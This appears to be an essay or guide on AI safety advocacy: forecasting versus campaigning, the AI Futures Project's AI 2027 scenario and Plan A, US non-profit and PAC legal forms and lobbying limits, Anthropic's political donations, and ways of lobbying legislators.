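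He attributes several defeats to this gap. He argues that advocates in 2023 should have expected AI's growing economic value to weaken governments' interest in safety, and close ties to one party to put President Biden's executive order at risk. They should also have seen that legal thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model would become less accurate over time, which he thinks contributed to the veto of SB-1047.

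Some of this is hindsight, because advocates who relied on the field's best-known forecasters might have been just as surprised by the veto of SB-1047. People who are good at forecasting AI are not necessarily good at forecasting politicians. Kokotajlo told Sun that he thought an early draft of *AI 2027* had the bill becoming law.

Leicht's case for using forecasts at all is stronger. An AI policy proposal can be out of date by the time it is finished. Politicians have few settled views on AI, so a single event can change many of their positions. And because commercial and geopolitical interests block most legislation outside short policy windows, advocates have to guess in advance what will open the next one.

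Leicht therefore wants each organisation to choose one trajectory and arrange nearly everything around it, including its allies, its hiring and its public image. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would work closely with unions and write policies that combine AI safety with help for displaced workers. When the losses came, politicians would already think of it as a group that cared about jobs. He expects organisations that hedge to lose out to whoever already dominates the subject, such as unions on jobs or the national security establishment on defence.

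Leicht concedes that a wrong bet could leave an organisation nearly obsolete and might threaten its survival. He hopes the field as a whole will be safe because different organisations will make different bets. Suppose there are five equally likely trajectories and five organisations. If each organisation prepares for a different trajectory, one will be ready whichever occurs, but if they all prepare for the same one, there is a four in five chance that none will be. Funders would therefore have to encourage organisations to spread out, and then be willing to support the four that bet wrong. Leicht recognises that coordination could instead push everyone towards the same bet.

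The window of September 2026 is a partial test. Leicht had expected windows to follow events such as the first major misuse of AI or the first visible job losses, but this one followed a researcher's resignation and calls from company leaders for slower development. A group that had focused only on jobs would have had no special claim to attention, whereas groups with a general message about catastrophic risk already had something relevant to say. One window is not much evidence, though, and those groups got little of what they wanted.

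Leicht and Green-Lowe differ mainly over how much a campaign depends on the forecast. For a measure that would be worth having whenever AI arrives, such as independent audits, Green-Lowe is probably right that the date hardly affects what advocates should ask for, though it can still affect when they ask and with which allies. Someone has to work out the timing and the alliances. Anyone who can read a forecast critically and understands how a congressional committee works could do this, even if they are not a forecaster.

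### From *AI 2027* to Plan A

The AI Futures Project has moved from forecasting to recommendations, so its work gives some idea of what each arrangement involves. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during a race with China. In one ending the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the United States slows down and people stay in control.

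Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. Kokotajlo estimated that the work took five people more than half a year. They held war games to get ideas for the strangest parts, and more than 100 people commented on one draft. They also consulted congressional staff and Washington think-tank researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

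Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website. Part of the attraction was Kokotajlo's record. Sun and many other readers thought his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had held up well. Lifland had also done well in forecasting competitions, and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the AI Futures Project.

The team made no special effort to reach powerful people. In a public question session soon after publication, a reader asked whether they had tried to get people like Sam Altman, Nancy Pelosi or JD Vance to read their work. "Not really," one of them answered, explaining that they were writing for a broad audience and expected the scenario to reach some of those people anyway. Other readers urged them to hire a publicist. Vance did read it, but the Accord that President Trump later signed is very different from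 the slowdown in the scenario.

Another reader asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. He worried that "mere prediction" was not enough, because most people he knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with despair. The team replied that governments and companies could do a great deal, that it planned to write a "playbook" of recommendations, and that it might even agree with him, depending on what he meant by a pause. A third reader listed political actions such as lobbying key officials, putting electoral pressure on politicians and campaigning for a pause. A team member answered that all of them were possible but that he or she had no strong opinion about which would work best.

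That was a reasonable position for people who had not yet decided what to recommend, but it would have been harder to defend for long, given how little time they thought there was. The playbook became *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project says took up most of the team's time for a year.

The plan centres on an agreement between the United States and China that each side can check. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would keep their AI chips at registered sites. Auditors would check that the monitoring technology there worked and that nobody had tampered with it, while other auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went to those sites. The United States could then be confident that its inspectors could see what at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were doing, and China would know nearly as much about America's.

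Kokotajlo defended the AI Futures Project's plan in long interviews, including one with the 80,000 Hours podcast in late July. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he discussed how the two countries might reach an agreement and the most likely alternatives to the plan, good and bad. Some readers doubted that the plan would persuade anyone in government. One complained in an online discussion that politicians neither know nor care what an acausal trade is. (An acausal trade is a hypothetical bargain between parties that cannot communicate but can predict each other's behaviour.) He suspected that much of the plan was too strange for anyone who did not already share its assumptions.

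In September, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. By then the organisation, once legally named Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, was publishing proposals for domestic regulation as well as an international plan. It is still a research charity, however, and has left marches and election spending to others.

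Even this limited change helped delay the group's next forecast. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the delay partly to the rush to publish Plan A and the proposals for domestic regulation. Running a campaign would presumably have delayed the forecast further.

### Prediction or persuasion?

Some critics thought the project had been doing advocacy from the beginning. Sun summarises several of their arguments in her introduction to the interview. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that *AI 2027* hid how much influence people have over events, and used its authors' credentials to make doom look inevitable. Ben Recht argued that such forecasts present advocacy as empirical work, because forecasters always frame them to serve their own goals. A blogger known as titotal found errors in the model behind the dates and thought the scenario gave a dangerous illusion of certainty. Sun herself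 doubted many of the predictions but liked the format.

Kokotajlo answered that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues wrote down what they thought would happen. They had no particular lesson in mind, he said, though they hoped readers would draw some. He also argued that people learn from writing scenarios. During one war game, the players used advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, so two governments could trust each other to keep a treaty. His team had not thought of that before.

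Kokotajlo accepted much of the criticism about certainty. Each extra claim makes a whole story less likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of being entirely right. Kokotajlo called the chance of events happening exactly as in *AI 2027* "extremely small". To address this, he wanted other people to write competing scenarios so that readers could see a range of futures. The project held a contest to encourage this, but it received only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

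The objection that troubled Kokotajlo most was that the scenario might help bring about the race it described. AI companies could use it to raise money, or cite it to justify cutting corners on safety by arguing that China or a rival would do the same. He told Sun that this kept him up at night a bit. He replied that the companies would have found other excuses, and that people can't steer away from a danger they haven't heard about. The second point is convincing, but the first is harder to assess because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the scenario.

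The scenario's dates were based on detailed forecasts of computing power and AI progress, but its politics had no comparable support. In the ending where people stay in control, Vance wins the 2028 election after making good decisions about AI. During the question session, a reader asked whether this was meant to flatter him. The authors answered that it was their best estimate, although they had written that ending on the assumption that things would turn out reasonably well. Kokotajlo later told Sun that nobody knew who would win and that they had just picked their best guess. Policymakers reading the scenario for advice would have been relying on its least researched parts.

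Overall, the charge that the forecasters invented their predictions to promote a cause looks weak, because they gave dates that could prove them wrong and later published changes that embarrassed them. The presentation looks more like advocacy. Alexander rewrote the text to hold readers' attention, and the title named 2027 even though Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was finishing the scenario. The team considered setting the whole story a year later, but decided that this would take too long and change none of the implications, so they disclosed the difference in a footnote. Defenders of the title say that no alternative would have attracted as much attention, which may be true, but a campaigner would choose a title for the same reason.

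### When the dates moved

That choice brought the AI Futures Project unwelcome press coverage when its forecasts moved later. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other newspapers published similar stories. The project replied in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

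Its main complaint was that journalists had compared two different measures. 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, while the new dates were closer to medians, the point by which there is an even chance that the event has happened. A forecaster might give an 18 per cent chance to 2027, 14 per cent to 2028, 11 per cent to 2029 and 9 per cent to 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative chance first passes 50 per cent in that year. A newspaper comparing the two could report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

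Some of the stories had also credited Kokotajlo with a date from Lifland's settings, the default on the project's website. The project team changed the default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. They admitted that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

They also published a history of their median forecasts for when AI will match top human experts, though they used looser definitions in earlier years.

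| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The journalists were right that the forecasts had moved, although their comparison was bad. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding earlier.

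The history also shows that forecasters can influence one another. In 2021, Lifland's median was 31 years later than Kokotajlo's, but it was only about three years later when they published *AI 2027*. Lifland gives good reasons for most of his changes, such as AI doing better on tests than he had expected. But he thinks that in 2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035 partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. If this can happen to a careful forecaster in a research group, it would probably be worse in an organisation whose staff and donors had all joined because they believed time was short.

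Forecasters are expected to revise their dates in public, but a campaigner who does so gives opponents an easy line of attack. A reader in the 2025 question session had warned that the scenario's title would invite ridicule once 2027 had passed and make it harder for the authors to influence policy. The damage seems limited so far, as the Senate subcommittee heard Kokotajlo eight months after the bad headlines. The authors' credibility will face a harder test if 2027 ends without anything like the events in the scenario.

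### Practical safeguards

Publishing a complete record, including the forecasts that turned out badly, is probably the most useful way for a forecaster to stay credible while making recommendations. The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and anyone can check how its dates have changed. It would have had less to explain if it had put its median forecasts beside the title in 2025. Committing to publication dates in advance would also help, because an organisation could not hold back an awkward forecast until after a hearing or a vote.

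Forecasters can also predict whether their own proposals will be adopted. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has estimated how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, and revised the estimate soon after publishing the plan. Readers can use such an estimate to distinguish what he hopes for from what he expects, and later to check whether he was too optimistic about his own influence. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who believe they are influencing policy ask themselves which officials they have spoken to in the past month, and what those officials will now do differently.

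Having different staff write the forecasts and the recommendations would reduce the pressure to make the forecasts fit, but small organisations can't easily do this. Lifland and Brendan Halstead are lead authors of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and both also helped write Plan A and the proposals for domestic regulation. A group of that size could instead ask outside forecasters to review its numbers before publication, preferably including some who expect advanced AI to take much longer. It should also disclose who pays for the work. The AI Futures Project names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, as one of its two main funders, but describes the other only as a major individual donor.

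Forecasters who decide to campaign can put the campaign into a separate organisation with its own board, budget and spokespeople. The research charity can then keep its lobbying within legal limits, and the campaigners can choose slogans without committing the forecasters to them. But readers will give this separation little weight if the same person directs both organisations and writes the forecasts.

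## Choosing a legal form and a source of money

A research charity that wants to campaign through a separate organisation must choose a legal form for it. In the United States, the form determines how much the new group may lobby, whether it may take sides in elections, and whether its donors save tax or stay anonymous. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, oversees charities and other non-profits. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates money in federal elections.

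### What each form may do

The tax code lets donors to a 501(c)(3) charity deduct their gifts, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit and may also do campaign work if that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A political action committee (PAC) raises limited contributions and may give limited sums to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

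| Form | Lobbying | Federal elections | Who may fund it | Public disclosure | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | No support for or opposition to candidates | Anyone; gifts are tax-deductible | Annual return, usually without donors' names | 80% of IRS decisions on full applications within 191 days |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Unlimited | Allowed if not the primary activity | Anyone; gifts are not deductible as charity | Annual return, usually without donors' names | Can start at once; must notify the IRS within 60 days |
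| PAC | Not its usual purpose | Up to $3,500 per candidate per election, or $5,000 once established | Individuals, up to $5,000 a year each; other PACs | Names of donors who give more than $200 a year; spending | Days; must register within 10 days of passing $1,000 |
| Super PAC | Not its usual purpose | Unlimited independent expenditure; no gifts to candidates | Individuals, companies and unions, without limit | Names of donors who give more than $200 a year; spending | Days; must register within 10 days of passing $1,000 |

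The contribution limits come from the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* and cover the 2025–26 elections. The FEC adjusts the $3,500 figure for inflation in odd-numbered years, so it is due to change in 2027. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not fund either kind of committee.

A PAC can give a candidate $5,000 per election once it is six months old, has more than 50 donors and has given to at least five candidates. The primary and general elections count separately, so it can usually give one candidate $10,000 in all. Anthropic set up an ordinary PAC in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). If 500 employees each gave it the maximum of $5,000 a year, it would collect $2.5 million a year but still could not give any one candidate more than that $10,000. A donor who wants to spend millions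 supporting a candidate needs a super PAC.

A super PAC can be running within days. It needs a bank account and a treasurer, and it may not receive or spend money while the treasurer's post is vacant (Venable, *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC*, 2026). A 501(c)(4) can begin work immediately. It notifies the IRS online and pays a $50 fee, and applying for a formal ruling is optional.

Charities wait longer for IRS approval. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding four-fifths of full applications within 191 days, about a quarter of the time a group has if it expects two years. Very small charities can use a shorter form, for which most decisions took 22 days. A charity may operate while it waits, but cautious donors often wait for the approval before giving. A common solution is to use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a new project and charges a fee.

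The tax deduction can be worth the wait. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every deducted dollar, giving about $1.54 million to a charity costs the same as giving $1 million to a 501(c)(4).

### The charity's lobbying limit

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and the law does not define "substantial". A charity can replace this vague test with fixed limits by filing a short form, a choice known as the 501(h) election. Churches and private foundations may not use it. The limits depend on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes each year, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity that spends $2 million would work out its limit like this:

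| Part of the budget | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total: $2 million** | | **$250,000** |

The charity may spend at most a quarter of the $250,000 total, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). It could spend the whole amount on direct lobbying.

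Larger charities are allowed to spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. The limit is 12.5 per cent for the charity above but about 6 per cent for one that spends $17 million a year. At that size the limit reaches its maximum of $1 million, so a charity that spends $50 million a year is also allowed $1 million.

A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption. Section 4911 of the tax code, as published by Counsel Stack, applies the grassroots limit separately. If the charity above spent $100,000 on grassroots lobbying, it would owe $9,375 on the $37,500 above its grassroots limit, even if its total lobbying stayed under $250,000.

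The tax code defines lobbying narrowly, so these limits restrict less than they appear to. Direct lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators, their staff or other officials involved in making laws. A message to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it expresses such a view and encourages people to act on it. An advertisement warning that superintelligence could kill everyone is therefore not lobbying if it mentions no legislation.

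Non-partisan analysis does not count as lobbying either. A charity may conclude that a bill is good or bad, provided it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own opinion and does not circulate the work only to people on one side. It loses this exception if the report directly urges readers to contact their legislators. The code also exempts technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, so Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony would not have used up any of the AI Futures Project's allowance if the subcommittee invited him in writing. A charity may also defend its own existence or tax status before a legislature, and tell its members about a bill as long as it does not urge them to lobby.

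Most work on executive action also falls outside the definition, because "legislation" covers what legislatures and voters in referendums decide. A charity can press the White House for an executive order, or a government department for stricter testing, without counting the cost as lobbying. The rules on treaties matter to groups seeking a global ban. Treasury regulations treat a treaty as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating it. Until then, a charity can spend as much as it likes calling for one.

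### How Public First combines the forms

Few organisations can do everything they want within one legal form. Public First, launched in late 2025 by former members of Congress Brad Carson (a Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Republican), combines a 501(c)(4) with super PACs. The 501(c)(4), Public First Action, is the parent body. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists three affiliated super PACs: the bipartisan Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

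Public First Action can lobby, pay for advertisements about policy and accept money without publishing donors' names. The super PACs can spend all their money on elections. Having a super PAC for each party probably helps with candidates and donors, since a Republican may not want support from a committee that also tries to elect Democrats.

Organisations can also give money to each other. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public usually sees only that organisation's name. The filings name Public First Action, for example, but not its donors. Critics call such funding dark money.

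The industry's network also divides its money between committees. Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of two affiliates, Think Big PAC and American Mission PAC, in the same quarter.

### Staying independent of campaigns

Under the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an advertisement is coordinated with a candidate only if it meets three conditions. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. Its content must be electoral, for example because it asks people to vote for a candidate, or because it names a House candidate and runs in that candidate's district within 90 days of the election. The payer and the campaign must also have interacted in one of the ways listed in the rules. A coordinated advertisement counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

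The prohibited interactions include making an advertisement at the candidate's request, letting the campaign help choose its timing or audience, and making it after a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans. An advertisement can also count as coordinated, even without an agreement, if a consultant who worked for the candidate within the previous 120 days passes on inside knowledge that shapes it.

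Much contact remains legal. An advocate may ask a candidate what she thinks about preemption, and a super PAC may use anything on her website. But if she adds that she is short of money for television in the last week, the conversation is now about her campaign's needs. A network that lobbies sitting legislators and also spends on their re-election therefore has good reason to separate the staff who do each job. The FEC recognises a written firewall between them as a defence, provided it stops the information from passing.

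In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The ruling does not allow super PACs to coordinate with candidates.

The FEC needs four members to act on a complaint but had only two in October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026). By December it had gone 19 months without enough members to hold a meeting on possible violations, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). A group that expects superintelligence by 2030 would still be unwise to ignore campaign finance rules, because the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations and opponents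 could use the accusation immediately.

### Britain and the European Union

An American group could not simply copy Public First in Britain or the European Union. British charities have no fixed cap on lobbying. In England and Wales they may campaign for changes in the law that further their charitable purposes, but political campaigning cannot be the reason they exist, and they may not support a party or candidate. A group set up mainly to change the law therefore usually operates as an ordinary non-profit company. Britain is much stricter about elections. At the 2024 general election, an outside group could spend only £700 campaigning for or against a candidate in a constituency, and less than £1 million on national campaigning. Advocacy groups may not buy political advertising on television or radio at any time. In the European Union, national law governs legal forms and elections. The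 main requirement at EU level is disclosure. Groups that want to meet commissioners and other senior officials must join the Transparency Register, where non-profits give their budgets and main sources of funding. New EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, and Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

### Foundations, small donors and AI company staff

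Foundations can support an organisation for years, and those that fund AI safety employ people who understand it. The AI Futures Project reported in September 2025 that it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. But there are few such funders, so a handful of refusals can close an organisation, as happened to the Center for AI Policy. Tax law also encourages foundations to fund research, because a private foundation pays a penalty tax on a grant earmarked for lobbying, although it may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its legal limits.

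An organisation funded by small donors is freer to choose its policies, because no single donor can threaten its budget. Some donors may also be willing to call a legislator or attend a meeting. But it takes many small donors to replace a large one. The AI Futures Project collects small gifts through the funding website Manifund, where one supporter gave $100 and later $102. It would need 14,400 gifts of $100 to replace its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

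AI company staff can give much more, and quickly. According to Citation Needed's list of donors, six people at Anthropic gave Public First's super PACs $3.15 million in May and June 2026, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios reports that employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future. Employees evidently don't always give on their employer's behalf. Still, people who own shares in an AI company have a financial interest in how governments regulate it, and few outsiders will distinguish a chief executive's money from the company's.

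Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and backed by a few technology workers, supports AI safety rules and workers' rights. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, compared with $31.5 million for Leading the Future.

### Is Anthropic buying rules that suit it?

A company can give more than nearly any individual. According to Anthropic (2026), it gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July, for a total of $40 million. Some accounts, including Citation Needed's, still list $20 million because they include only the February gift.

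Accounts also differ on what the money was for. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) presented the gift as help for candidates. In July, Anthropic wrote that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election.

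That restriction matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. The money can also raise the legal limit on a group's election spending. The IRS has never said exactly what makes an activity "primary", but lawyers often treat half of a group's total spending as the ceiling for election work. By that standard, a 501(c)(4) with $40 million in unrestricted money could spend just under $20 million on elections. If a company then gave it another $40 million for education alone, its total would double, and it could spend almost all of the original $40 million on elections.

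The network has other important backers besides Anthropic. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied less than a quarter of that, and its July gift would have raised its share to 40 per cent at most. Citation Needed's claim that the network is "funded chiefly" by Anthropic therefore looks too strong, though most of the other donors are anonymous and some may have ties to the company.

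Citation Needed also reports that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. Regulation can benefit a large company by imposing costs that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. A compulsory audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. A company that already does what a new law requires may also win customers from rivals that do not. In September's Senate talks, Anthropic resisted at least one rule that might have constrained it, the Commerce Department's continuing power to obtain injunctions.

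Anthropic said in February that AI companies are responsible for making sure the technology serves the public as well as themselves. According to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, it also pointed out that opponents of regulation already had vast resources. Leading the Future, one of those opponents, was planning to spend $125 million that year. Safety groups that refused all company money would have found it very hard to compete.

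A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still be good for everyone else, so critics have to show what is wrong with the rule as well as who gains from it. The argument about small competitors is weak against laws such as SB-53, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers. Public First's allies have also asked for more than Anthropic has. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the network, signed the September letter calling for binding standards set by the government, while Anthropic was concentrating on disclosure.

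A more serious worry is that a group might censor itself once it depends on one company. A group funded by Anthropic, for example, could campaign honestly for audits and still hesitate to criticise Anthropic's safety record or support a halt that would stop its research. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because they would see only the campaigns that went ahead. A group that takes company money can reduce the risk by publishing the terms of each gift and raising enough from other sources to survive without it. Supporting a rule that its donor publicly opposes would be better evidence of independence than any statement. Company money probably makes no sense for organisations, such as PauseAI, that want to stop the frontier companies' main line of work.

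In October, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new fund for the public benefit, if its stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), none of that equity will go to lobbying or political giving. Employees are free to decide what to do with their own shares.

### More money than the field can absorb

Those employees may soon have a lot of money to give. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees often have to wait months after an offering to sell their shares, so much of the new money may not reach politics until 2027.

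Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, warned before the offering that this wealth would reach too few organisations. Donors in a hurry look for groups with experienced political staff, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress, and he thinks only a handful qualify. Those groups get the money and build a longer record, which makes them more attractive to the next donor. Anthropic's giving fits the pattern, since both of its large gifts went to the same organisation.

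Leicht thinks it is dangerous that the existing groups have all adopted roughly the same strategy. They oppose federal preemption, expect to get a better deal by waiting, and have joined a broad alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists that would never accept preemption in return for rules on frontier AI. When Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed such an exchange in a draft of nearly 300 pages, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he doubts it would have passed anyway. But he worries that other politicians who care about safety will conclude that any new idea could prompt an advertising campaign against them.

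Leicht also expects concentrated money to provoke opposition. If AI safety spending comes from one recognisable cluster of groups, opponents can raise money against it and candidates can win votes by rejecting it. They need not match it dollar for dollar. He points to the New York primary in which the rival networks spent heavily over one candidate, who lost, and says some early donors were disappointed. He would prefer separate organisations that can talk to national security conservatives, pro-technology moderates and left-wing populists in their own terms.

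Supporters of concentrating money reply that a single well-funded strategy works best in politics. They expect Democrats to lead on regulation, and they think no Democrat will build a majority without unions and child safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overestimates what additional spending achieves. An organisation's early spending gives politicians a message that suits them and a reason to care about AI. Once it has done that for its natural allies, more money mostly goes into trying to win elections, which is far harder. A new group aimed at politicians nobody has reached may therefore achieve more with the same sum.

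That seems right if the new group reaches different people, but five organisations trying to persuade the same senators would mainly increase spending on salaries. Several groups with different demands also make it easier for a reluctant legislator to quote one against another. Leicht accepts some conflict because he thinks nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. His case is weaker for measures that most of the field already supports, such as independent audits, because one joint request is probably more persuasive there.

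Leicht also concedes that it may seem undemocratic to worry about whether rich donors can find organisations that match their opinions. He would have preferred to work on campaign finance reform, but he thinks the money will come regardless and will do less damage if it is spread widely.

He wants future donors to say now which policies and candidates they would support, so that people can start building organisations before the money arrives. Existing foundations could find founders, pay for early polling and help recruit senior political staff. Those staff would need freedom to choose their own tactics, since the best ones are unlikely to take instructions from AI safety funders. All this takes much longer than registering an organisation. A donor who sells shares in the spring of 2027 could register a super PAC the same week, but it would have no reputation in Washington while Congress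 was writing that year's AI bills.

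## Persuading legislators and their staff

Organisations build a reputation in Washington largely by dealing with the same offices repeatedly, which is hard for a small group. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, while the Center for AI Policy had about ten staff in total. Safety groups therefore have to choose carefully what they ask for and whom they ask.

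### From a request to a bill

Advocates need a request that one legislator can act on. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes a briefing on superintelligence given by García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. Halfway through, one of them stopped her and complained, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps much earlier.

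She also advises campaigners to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal they would give up. Someone who would accept either a carbon tax or a trading scheme, for example, has more room to bargain than someone who insists on one. An advocate who has not thought about this will struggle when a staff member asks which of five provisions matters most.

Campaigners can also give up too much too early. The first MPs and staff who saw ControlAI's campaign statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should have a lot of evidence before they change a central message. The signatures don't prove that the word was harmless, though, because a milder statement might have attracted more.

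Advocates then need to find the people who control the bill. In Congress, a committee chair usually decides whether a bill gets a hearing or a vote, and party leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. A group that takes whatever meetings it can get may end up with many friendly offices but none on the relevant committee. Democrats will take over the committee chairs in January, so advocates need to revise any list of key legislators they drew up in 2026. In Britain, the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so ministers matter more than most other MPs.

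American advocates mostly meet staff. Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's last director, estimates that the average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In December 2024 he met people in at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. An advocate can easily spend the whole meeting explaining such things and leave without finding out what the office is working on or what worries its member.

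Rushing can also make an advocate look like a salesperson. García Martínez was once dismayed when a colleague accepted an MP's offer of coffee, because the queue was long and the meeting was already short. The colleague later told her that people who make time only for their talking points seem to want only a signature. García Martínez also recommends admitting what one doesn't know, since parliamentarians meet plenty of people who sound sure of themselves.

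If a legislator's office likes an idea, it needs the text of a bill or amendment. Legislatures employ professional drafters, but advocates can supply a first draft or suggest changes to an existing bill. ControlAI wrote its British bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Groups with a research background often send a paper instead. Staff may praise it but do nothing, because the hardest part, turning the idea into legal text, is still to be done.

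Green-Lowe told advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties. He thinks safety advocates were careless to push for President Biden's executive order without any Republicans on record in support. The order appealed to people who thought Congress would be too slow, but he argues that it would have reduced the risk only a little and made it harder to pass the laws needed later. Sponsors from both parties do not guarantee that safety groups will support a bill. Three Democrats and three Republicans released the Great American AI Act in June 2026, and safety groups attacked it the same week. A sponsor who never speaks to colleagues about a bill also adds little, and this becomes clear when no more sponsors join.

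Constituents can show a legislator that voters care, and experts can answer questions that the advocate cannot. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, estimates that those emails directly produced five to ten signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made MPs more willing to accept a meeting. Campaigns that aim for volume tend to produce identical messages, often from people outside the constituency, and legislators' offices tend to send standard replies.

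Advocates also have to return to the offices they have met. García Martínez held about 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, and 140 of them were introductions. That makes sense for a campaign collecting its first supporters, but getting a clause through a legislature usually takes many conversations with the same few people. If an enthusiastic office has forgotten the subject three months later, nobody has followed up properly.

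### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen founded the centre in 2023 to seek laws strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction. In April 2024 it published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which a new federal agency would have licensed the most dangerous systems. No member of Congress introduced the bill, which also included independent evaluations, hardware security, tougher liability and emergency powers.

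Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to adopt the bill quickly. He wanted the text to be ready, and congressional offices to know about it, when a crisis made them willing to act. In the meantime, the centre promoted smaller measures. Its 2025 plan focused on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and requiring companies to plan for emergencies.

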